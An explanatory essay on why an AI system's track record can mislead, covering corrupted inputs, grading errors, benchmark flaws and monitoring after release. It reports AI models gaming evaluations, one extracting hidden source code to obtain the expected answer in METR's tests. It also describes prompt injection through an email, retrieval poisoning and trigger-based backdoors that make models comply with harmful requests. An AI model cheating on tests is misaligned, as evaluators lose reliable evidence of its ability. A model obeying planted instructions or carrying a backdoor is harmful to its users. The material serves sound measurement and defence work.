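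That calculation treats *c* as a stable rate, like the rate at which detectors break. An attacker decides when to attack, and may do so more often once an attack has worked. The attacker also chooses which cases to alter, so a bank could lose a million pounds on one wrongly approved payment even if its classifier judged every other payment that day correctly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that random corruption is more relevant than worst-case corruption for most medical uses. The argument seems reasonable for a hospital ward, where few people would profit from a wrong diagnosis. It is less convincing for an insurer that uses the same software to check claims, because a claimant may have a reason to alter the scan.

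### False and planted text

Many language models now read web pages, internal documents and the results of software tools before they answer. Some of this input may be false. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might take a drug dose from a guideline that the hospital withdrew two years ago.

Whether an outdated medical guideline counts as a corrupted input depends on what it is supposed to represent. If a doctor asks an assistant to summarize the old guideline, the document is sound and an accurate summary is a correct answer. If she asks for the right dose today, the document misrepresents current practice, and the assistant will be wrong if it repeats the old dose.

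False text is harder to screen out than a noisy image because it can be fluent and well formatted. It can also affect very specific questions. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues studied language models that answer questions using a searchable database. When they planted only five texts per question in a database of millions, the models gave the false answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. A record of the models' answers to other questions would not reveal the problem, because those answers could be as good as before.

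Planted text can also contain instructions. An agent reading an email to find a delivery date may find an instruction to forward the whole mailbox and mistake it for a request from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike blur or noise, it can make the agent carry out a different task. The agent could report the correct delivery date and still send the mailbox to a stranger, so a count of wrong answers is a poor measure of the damage.

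### Corrupted training data

A corrupted training example can affect answers for many later patients whose scans are sound, whereas a noisy scan affects the answer for one patient.

A faulty sensor can corrupt both the inputs a system uses and the data it learns from. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of data problems in systems such as industrial machines and driverless cars. One study simulated a monitor for hydraulic equipment that kept learning from sensors as their readings drifted away from the true values. Its recall, the share of real faults that it caught, fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the bad data recovered much of the loss. Gopinath and colleagues warn that such faults can be hard to notice, because a drift alarm that compares new data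 with the corrupted training data may not go off.

Unlike a fall in recall of that size, a backdoor may not show up in a track record. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase or pattern. Suppose a classifier always fails on scans with a certain rare mark, and one scan in a million has it. This lowers the classifier's overall accuracy by about 0.0001 percentage points, and there is a 99.9% chance that none of the hospital's 1,000 graded scans has the mark. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 3 million scans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

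If the mark occurred only by accident, the hospital could reasonably ignore a fault that affects one patient in a million. But an attacker who knows about the trigger could put the mark on every scan that matters to them, even if no scan in the record has it.

#### How few poisoned documents are enough

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which would make large models very difficult to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports a joint test of this assumption by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

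The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger models. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

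Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which companies adapt a model to its use. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

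The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive companies' later safety training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. However, a larger training set did not dilute the poison in the study, so the size of a training set is not a reason to assume that a model is safe.

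#### Backdoors that no test can find

A tester might find an ordinary backdoor by trying enough inputs or studying the model closely enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found in these ways. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications that the company has not seen and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the classifier approves it.

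Their strongest result about track records applies to a tester who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. For any classifier, there can be a version with a backdoor that gives the same answers on every input the tester could feasibly find without the key. The versions with and without the backdoor would therefore have identical records, however long the bank tested them.

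In some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who has the complete model and its training data. Both results assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, and much of modern encryption relies on the same assumption. The results show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but they are not evidence that any company has sold one.

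They also concern a dishonest trainer, who has more power than an outsider who only plants documents. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this difference matters. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with full access can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. He needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, because the training procedure that taught the rule to the attacker's model can also teach it to a model of his own. But he first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result does not give him a way to detect whether a model has a backdoor at all.

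*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some problems a defender can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Where no such method applies, the bank needs some reason to trust the company or some control over the training, because the classifier's record cannot provide either.

### Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

Suppose that the hospital's accuracy has dropped from 96% to 78%. Very different causes could produce the same drop:

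| Situation | Share corrupted | Accuracy on sound scans | Accuracy on corrupted scans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 4% | 98% | 48% | 96% |
| More corrupted scans | 40% | 98% | 48% | 78% |
| Worse results on sound scans | 4% | 79% | 48% | 78% |
| Some of each | 20% | 90% | 30% | 78% |

A quick check is to run last year's scans through the classifier again. An ordinary image classifier should give the same answers. If it does not, someone has changed the software, its threshold or the way the hospital prepares the images. A system built on a language model needs several runs of each case, because its answers can vary from run to run.

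If the old scans produce the old answers, the hospital can check this year's scans. Staff draw a random sample and keep the scans they can confirm belong to the right patient and came from a working machine with adequate exposure. If the classifier is right on 196 of 200 verified scans, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 95% to 99%, so poor inputs are the likely cause of the drop to 78%. If it is right on only 158, corruption cannot be the main explanation. The verified scans may have become harder to classify, for instance because more of them are taken at the bedside, or the reference answers may be wrong.

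Staff can repair some inputs, which allows a more direct test. When they find a misfiled scan, they can link it to the right patient and grade the answer again. Every error that disappears was due to the filing. A blurred scan is harder to repair, since the hospital should not expose a patient to more radiation just to test its software.

#### Provenance and redundant sensors

Provenance records show where each input came from and what happened to it before it reached the system. For a scan, they might include the machine, the time, the operator and any processing of the image. In the case with 40% corrupted scans, the system would make about 220 errors per 1,000 scans, about 208 of them on corrupted scans. If the records showed that almost all of those 208 scans came from one machine after a certain date, the technicians would know to check what changed on that machine around then.

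Gopinath and colleagues point out that provenance does not prove that the recorded values are correct. A record can correctly show that a scan came from machine B without revealing that machine B is faulty. Redundant sensors help detect such faults because they measure the same thing separately. If two thermometers in one room disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third will usually show which.

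Comparing sensors works only if they do not fail together. Three thermometers from the same badly calibrated batch may agree on the wrong temperature. Likewise, three web pages that give the same wrong dose may all have copied it from a fourth.

#### Splitting the change into two parts

When several things have changed at once, the hospital can calculate how much each contributed. It sorts the inputs into kinds, such as sound and corrupted. Let *w* be the share of inputs of one kind and *a* the accuracy on that kind, with a prime (′) for the later period. Then the change in overall accuracy is exactly

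Σ (w′ − w) × (a + a′)/2 + Σ (a′ − a) × (w + w′)/2

Both sums run over all the kinds of input. The first is the part due to the mix of inputs, and the second is the part due to accuracy within each kind. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this type of calculation in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between populations with different age structures.

In the last row of the table, the share of corrupted scans rose from 4% to 20%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 90% on sound scans and from 48% to 30% on corrupted ones:

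mix: (0.80 − 0.96) × 0.94 + (0.20 − 0.04) × 0.39 = −0.088

within kinds: (0.90 − 0.98) × 0.88 + (0.30 − 0.48) × 0.12 = −0.092

Of the 18 lost points, 8.8 came from the larger share of corrupted scans and 9.2 from worse results within the two groups. Repairing the detector would therefore solve only about half of the problem. The exact split depends on which accuracies are used in the calculation. Using last year's instead of the two-year averages would attribute 8.0 points to the larger share of corrupted scans, and using this year's would attribute 9.6.

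Accuracy on one kind of scan can fall without the classifier getting worse. "Corrupted" covers both darkened and blurred images, and a change from one to the other could lower accuracy by itself. The hospital can sort the scans more finely, by type of fault and by whether the patient was standing or in bed, but each group will then have fewer graded scans. Rerunning the old scans is still the better test of whether the classifier has changed.

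Staff also have to decide which scans are corrupted without knowing whether the classifier was right, because otherwise they may look for faults only after an error. In last year's record, the classifier was wrong on about 21 of the 40 corrupted scans. Staff who inspected only the errors would find only those scans and conclude that the classifier fails on every corrupted scan.

The calculation is worth doing even when overall accuracy has not changed. Suppose the hospital eliminates its corrupted scans while an update lowers the classifier's accuracy on uncorrupted scans from 98% to 96%. Overall accuracy is 96% in both years, because the cleaner inputs raised it by two points and the update lowered it by two, but the classifier's error rate on uncorrupted scans has doubled.

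## Errors in the grading

When the hospital marks an answer as wrong, the error may be in the answer key. A doctor may have recorded the wrong diagnosis at discharge, or a program may have misread the radiologist's report. The effect on the classifier's recorded accuracy depends on how often these errors occur and on whether the grader and the classifier make errors on the same cases.

### Independent errors

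Let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy and *e* the share of cases with a wrong reference answer. Suppose the two kinds of error are unrelated. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong reference always reverses the grade, so the hospital marks the classifier correct when the classifier and the reference are both right or both wrong.

recorded accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of 96% and an error rate of 5% in the references, this gives

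0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.912 + 0.002 = 91.4%

Out of 1,000 scans, the hospital would record 86 classifier errors. Only 38 would be real, and the other 48 would be correct answers that a wrong diagnosis contradicted. Someone who reviewed the list to find the classifier's weaknesses would mostly find mistaken diagnoses.

A perfect classifier would score only 95%, because *a* = 1 reduces the formula to 1 − e. Faulty references also make improvements look smaller. If a rival product made errors in 2% of cases instead of 4%, the hospital would record an error rate of 6.8% instead of 8.6%, a reduction of about a fifth instead of a half.

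Solving the formula for *a* gives the true accuracy:

a = (recorded accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The formula then converts a recorded 91.4% back to 96%. But the hospital in the example recorded 96%, which the formula converts to an impossible 101% when *e* = 5%. Luck could explain this, since a perfect classifier would have 950 answers marked correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the hospital's classifier had 960. If luck isn't the explanation, either the references must be wrong less than 5% of the time or their errors must be related to the classifier's.

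The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *e*. If specialists re-examine 100 diagnoses and find 5 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from about 2% to 11%. A recorded accuracy of 91.4% is then compatible with a true accuracy from 93% to 100%.

### Shared errors

Suppose that a scanner's failing detector hides the signs of pneumonia on 100 scans of sick patients. The classifier answers "no pneumonia" each time. The hospital grades it against a radiologist who looks at the same images and also sees no pneumonia, so it records an accuracy of 100% even though every answer was wrong. If only the classifier's input had been corrupted, the radiologist would have seen the pneumonia and the hospital would have recorded the errors.

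Let *s* be the share of all cases in which the classifier and the reference are both wrong. They are both right in a share a − e + s of the cases, so on a yes-or-no task

recorded accuracy = a − e + 2s

For a classifier that is right 96% of the time and references that are wrong 5% of the time, the overlap makes a large difference:

| Share of the classifier's errors where the reference is also wrong | Recorded accuracy |
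|---|---|
| None | 91.0% |
| 5% (independent errors) | 91.4% |
| Half | 95.0% |
| All | 99.0% |

Adding graders can reduce errors that are independent. If three radiologists each err independently on 5% of scans, their majority verdict is wrong on about 0.7%. But a majority vote doesn't help when all three look at the same faulty image. Catching that error takes a different kind of evidence, such as a CT scan or a laboratory test.

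### Checking a gauge against its own readings

The extreme case of a shared error is a grader who takes the answer key from the system under test. Philosophers discuss it as the bootstrapping problem, which Jonathan Vogel raised in 2000 against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. His example is a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge works well, although she has no reason to believe that it does. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning:

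1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

Roxanne repeats this many times and concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Every step seems to pass the reliabilist's test, since her eyesight, the gauge and her logic are all reliable. Yet she never put a dipstick into the tank, and a broken gauge would have given her an equally perfect record.

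The leap from many readings to a general rule is not the only weak point. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then "prove" its reliability from one reading, without generalising.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any other theory that lets people learn from a source before they have any reason to think it reliable. One reply is to forbid such learning. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends a qualified version of this reply, on which Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, however, James Van Cleve has argued that theories requiring people to have such a reason first lead to widespread scepticism. For example,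 it is hard to see how anyone could check their senses without using them.

Other philosophers let Roxanne trust the gauge about the fuel but not about its own reliability, so they need a principled reason for the difference. Titelbaum argues that an investigation cannot support a claim if no result could have counted against that claim. He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man and orders him to describe his conquests, inventing them if necessary. The king will hear convincing stories either way, so he should learn nothing from them. Jonathan Weisberg objects to the feedback in Roxanne's reasoning. The readings alone are little evidence that the gauge works, and her conclusion looks probable only because she adds beliefs about the tank that came from those same readings.

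Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping isn't a reliable process, since it makes any gauge look accurate, even a broken one. Reliabilists therefore need not endorse it. But this treats Roxanne's reasoning as bootstrapping in general, and someone could equally call it bootstrapping with a good gauge, which always leads to the truth. Briesen acknowledges that reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing between such descriptions, but points out that they need one anyway.

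Barnett objects to the strategy of stopping Roxanne's reasoning partway. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads full, it is hard to explain how she could reasonably stay undecided about whether the gauge was right.

These disputes leave the practical advice largely intact, because nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne should use a dipstick. A hospital can be in her position without noticing. Suppose that doctors copy the classifier's answer into the discharge diagnosis in a share *k* of cases and diagnose the rest correctly by themselves. If copying is unrelated to whether the answer was right, then

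recorded accuracy = k + (1 − k)a

A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would score 90% if doctors copied half of its answers, and 100% if they copied all of them. Titelbaum's principle suggests that the hospital should ask in advance what a wrong answer would look like in its records. If doctors always copy the classifier's answers, the records could never show that it was wrong.

### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

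Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with reference answers, and for a long time they mostly assumed those answers were right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the answers, or labels, in ten widely used sets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers reviewed each flagged example that the researchers selected. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches, and was about 6% for the ImageNet photographs. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the program did not flag.

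Correcting the labels left the ranking of the models unchanged. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and the corrected labels less often, so a higher score on the original labels indicated a worse network. Presumably the training labels contain mistakes similar to those in the test labels, and larger networks are better at learning them. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a modest 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled pictures would have been enough for the small network ResNet-18 to beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

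#### Two audits of coding tests

Benchmarks for coding agents often use programs as graders. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, the agent reads a description of a fault and changes the code. Hidden tests then run on the result. OpenAI helped popularise the benchmark in 2024, after experts had removed problems with obvious defects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solution details that the description did not specify. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%,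 the tests checked functionality that the description had not asked for.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because it did not cover the other 362. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions, because those would be more common among problems that o3 appeared to solve.

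Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible, with GPT-5.2 solving 31 such problems. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A model that has seen the solution can match its arbitrary details and so pass tests that a competent programmer who has not seen it will fail.

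OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later in 2026 audited it too. On the benchmark's 731 public problems, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests fail correct solutions, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

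The two OpenAI figures imply that models were passing many broken problems. If 70% of the problems are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests, lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

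### How to score cheating

In these audits most engineers could agree on what a correct solution was. In other cases, graders have to decide what they want to count. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

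| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the work as instructed, which is what a customer would want to know. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating would be harmless if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives a customer very little information about the model's programming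 ability, although it gives some about the model's skill at finding flaws in a test.

A longer test would narrow the confidence intervals but would not settle which rule to use. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could get different horizons for the same model even under the same rule.

### AI judges

Many answers, such as summaries or medical advice, are too varied for a fixed answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, allow such a judge to treat right and wrong answers differently. If it accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, then

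recorded accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)(1 − q₀)

Setting both shares to 1 − e gives the earlier formula. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A system with a true accuracy of 50% then scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the scores of weak systems and lower those of strong ones, so a real gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 24.

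Lee and colleagues undo this with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which also applies to medical screening tests:

a = (recorded accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

People must grade a sample of the answers to estimate the judge's two rates. The confidence interval for *a* then has to reflect the uncertainty from both the sample and the main test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the share of right answers differs between the sample and the test, as long as the judge's rates are the same in both.

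That condition can fail when developers compare two systems, because a judge may be more lenient towards one system's style. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 76%. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from either, but it accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, which are more persuasive. The raw scores are 78.0% for A and 81.8% for B. If the developers estimate the judge's rates on A's answers and use them to correct both scores, A gets 80.0% and B gets 84.5%, so the correction widens B's false lead from 3.8 points to 4.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and warns that such comparisons can point the wrong way "with high apparent confidence". The remedy is to have people grade a sample of each system's answers, which reduces the savings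 from using a judge.

Factors unrelated to correctness also affect judges' verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the wording of the judge's instructions and the answer's position. It notes that most evaluations still treat the verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

A judge may also share the blind spots of the system it grades. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, for example, the overconfident reviewers ran on the same models as the coding agents whose work they judged. AI reviewers can still help find faults in a benchmark. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a review by investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 27.4% of the problems as broken, not far from the human engineers' 34.1%. The agent review did much worse on lax tests, which it named as the main defect in only 4.1% of the problems, compared with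 the engineers' 9.4%.

### Answers that nobody checks

Grading can also mislead even when every grade is right, because hospitals check some answers more often than others. A positive scan usually leads to further tests, while a patient with a negative scan may go home without any. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and medical statisticians call it verification bias.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed its effect in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. One of their data sets covers 650 patients who had a liver scan. Doctors established the true state of the liver for only 344 of them:

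| Scan result | Patients | Checked | Diseased, among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 429 | 263 | 231 |
| Normal | 221 | 81 | 27 |

Among the checked patients, the scan detected 231 of 258 diseased livers, a sensitivity of 90%. It was normal for 54 of 86 healthy ones, a specificity of 63%. But doctors had checked 61% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 37% of those with normal scans, so they probably did not check many of the patients whose disease the scan missed.

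The correction assumes that unchecked patients resemble checked patients with the same scan result. Among all 429 patients with abnormal scans, about 377 would then be diseased (429 × 231/263), and among the 221 with normal scans, about 74 would be (221 × 27/81). This gives a sensitivity of 377/451, or 84%, and the same method gives a specificity of 74%. The scan missed about one in six diseased livers, compared with one in ten in the uncorrected figures.

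The assumption may be wrong, because doctors may have followed up a normal scan mainly when the patient looked ill. In that case, the unchecked patients were healthier than the checked ones, and the correction goes too far. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 94%.

A hospital can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking a random sample of negative answers, if the extra test is safe enough. Where it isn't, differences between decision-makers may help. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies decisions such as bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will reoffend only if a judge releases him. Lenient judges release more people, so their cases include outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. A hospital could similarly use results from doctors who order many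 follow-up tests, provided that patients reach doctors more or less at random.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a label on an X-ray, a prediction about the future can change the outcome later used to grade it. Suppose a program warns that 100 patients will develop a dangerous infection, and all of them would do so without treatment. If doctors treat them and prevent 60 of the infections, the hospital records 40 correct warnings and 60 false alarms. If a better drug prevents 80 out of 100 infections the next year, the share of correct warnings falls from 40% to 20%, although the program is as good as before and its warnings are doing more good.

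A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treating a patient because a program predicts his death, he may die as a result, and the hospital will count the prediction as correct.

Treatment can distort the outcomes used to grade a program even before anyone uses the program. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict deaths among pneumonia patients, using a data set of 14,199 cases. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors considered them especially at risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A prediction that an asthmatic patient would survive was therefore usually right when graded against these records. But if a hospital had used such predictions to send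 asthmatic patients home, it would have removed the care that made the predictions accurate.

A hospital can partly remedy this by recording a program's predictions without showing them to doctors. The predictions then cannot affect treatment, though doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about, as they did with the asthmatic patients. A randomised trial that shows the warnings for some patients and withholds them for others also measures whether the warnings help, but it is hard to justify once doctors have good reason to think they do. For some conditions, the hospital can grade a warning against a test taken before treatment starts, which avoids both the wait for the final outcome and the effect of the treatment. It can also adjust the results statistically for the treatment each patient received. This adjustment works only if the records include doctors' reasons for treating,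 and doctors often don't record their impression that a patient looked unwell.

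## Monitoring a system after release

The hospital's 96% comes from one year of scans. By the next year the patients may be different, a shadow that used to mean pneumonia may have another cause, or the manufacturer may have updated the classifier. Any of these changes can make the old figure wrong, and the hospital will notice only if it keeps checking the classifier's accuracy.

### How a record goes out of date

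A distribution shift is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to correct answers, after the period that the record covers. If *X* is a scan and *Y* the patient's true condition, researchers distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of scans, P(X) | What a given scan means, P(Y given X) | More scans taken at the bedside |
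| Label shift | How common each condition is, P(Y) | How each condition looks, P(X given Y) | More pneumonia in winter |
| Concept shift | What a given scan means, P(Y given X) | Possibly the mix of scans | A new drug causes shadows that look like pneumonia |

The hospital's new ward caused a covariate shift that lowered the expected accuracy to 93%. A label shift can have the same effect. Suppose the classifier detects 87% of pneumonias and clears 97% of the other patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, its accuracy is 96%. If that share rises to 40% in winter, accuracy falls to 93%, and if it drops to 2% in summer, accuracy rises to almost 97%.

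A real change may not fit any one kind of shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a disease that becomes more common in an epidemic while mutations and partly effective drugs alter its symptoms. They argue that users should care less about which kind of shift has occurred than about whether it does harm.

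Medical data can change in several ways at once. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes a set of radiology reports in which those from 2018 to 2022 differed measurably from those from 2017 in the patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, the length and vocabulary of the reports, and the recorded software versions.

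Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how models' accuracy changes after release. They paired four standard types of model with 32 data sets from weather records, hospital operations, airports and the stock market. In thousands of simulated releases, they trained a model on one year of data and compared its errors after a random interval with its errors at release. Performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. Some models got worse gradually, but one neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

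The 91% figure often cannot support broad claims about AI today. All the models predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature or a flight delay, and none was an image classifier or a language model. The 32 data sets also had limited variety, because 15 came from American airports and 11 were share prices. Some of the failures may be peculiar to this kind of task. For example, a model built from decision trees cannot predict a value above the highest one in its training data, so its predictions for a steadily rising share price will eventually be too low. The figure also measures how many pairs of model and data set got worse, not how much worse they got. The study shows that a model can fail without any visible break in its data, and that a change in the data does not always harm a model.

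### When the provider changes the system

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can change the answers its customers receive, sometimes by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting. The third came from a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for the company's chips, and could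 remove the most probable next word from consideration. The same request could succeed one time and fail the next.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and different faults on different platforms produced contradictory complaints. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

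A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to see in the average error rate. If a system normally has an error rate of 4%, and the fault makes every affected answer wrong, the rate rises only to 4.8%. Some users were much worse off than the average, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

A model's accuracy can differ between two tests even if the provider has changed nothing. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* describes how three hosted models were tested on X-rays of possible fractures and tested again a month later. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy went from 83.0% to 77.8%. Eight of its answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 32 such changes, 19 of them from wrong to right. Ordinary variation between runs could explain these changes,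 so one test on each date is not enough to detect an update.

#### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Pan and colleagues advise retesting a system after every change. They extend this advice to systems that modify themselves, and would treat each lasting modification as a repair that needs new tests. But a hospital does not have to start over if it can measure how much the new version differs from the old one.

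Suppose it runs both versions on 3,000 new scans, and they disagree on 60. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Experts therefore examine just those 60 scans instead of all 3,000, and find that the new version was right on 40 and the old one on 20. The new version is more accurate by 20/3,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2.

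The hospital can add this difference to the old 96% only if the old version would still be right on 96% of current scans. It also needs to test the new version with the settings planned for the wards, and to include enough of the cases where an error would be most dangerous. Lanotte (2026) shows why the last point matters in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, which concerns monitoring rules that an AI system proposes to revise. A revised rule can succeed on most cases but fail on those its designer most wanted to protect, so Lanotte requires separate evidence for the protected cases. Even that evidence applies to later cases only if conditions remain stable.

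For a language model, the hospital should compare how often the old and new versions disagree with how often two runs of the same version disagree. If the two numbers are similar, the update may have changed little on these inputs.

### A sequential test of the error rate

Suppose the hospital learns the correct diagnosis a few days after each of the classifier's answers, and wants an alarm if the error rate rises above 4%. It wants to check after every diagnosis, so it can't use the fixed-sample methods used for the original record. If it ran a separate test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

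A sequential test lets the hospital check the system after every output. The hospital keeps a running number, called the evidence, that starts at 1. It multiplies the evidence by 2 for each error and by 0.958 for each correct answer, and raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20. For example, 6 errors in 25 outputs would bring the evidence to 2⁶ × 0.958¹⁹, or about 28, so the hospital would raise the alarm by the 25th output at the latest.

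The two factors come from comparing an error rate of 8% with one of 4%. An error is twice as probable at 8% as at 4%, and a correct answer is 23/24 (0.92/0.96, or about 0.958) times as probable.

#### Why false alarms have a chance of at most 5%

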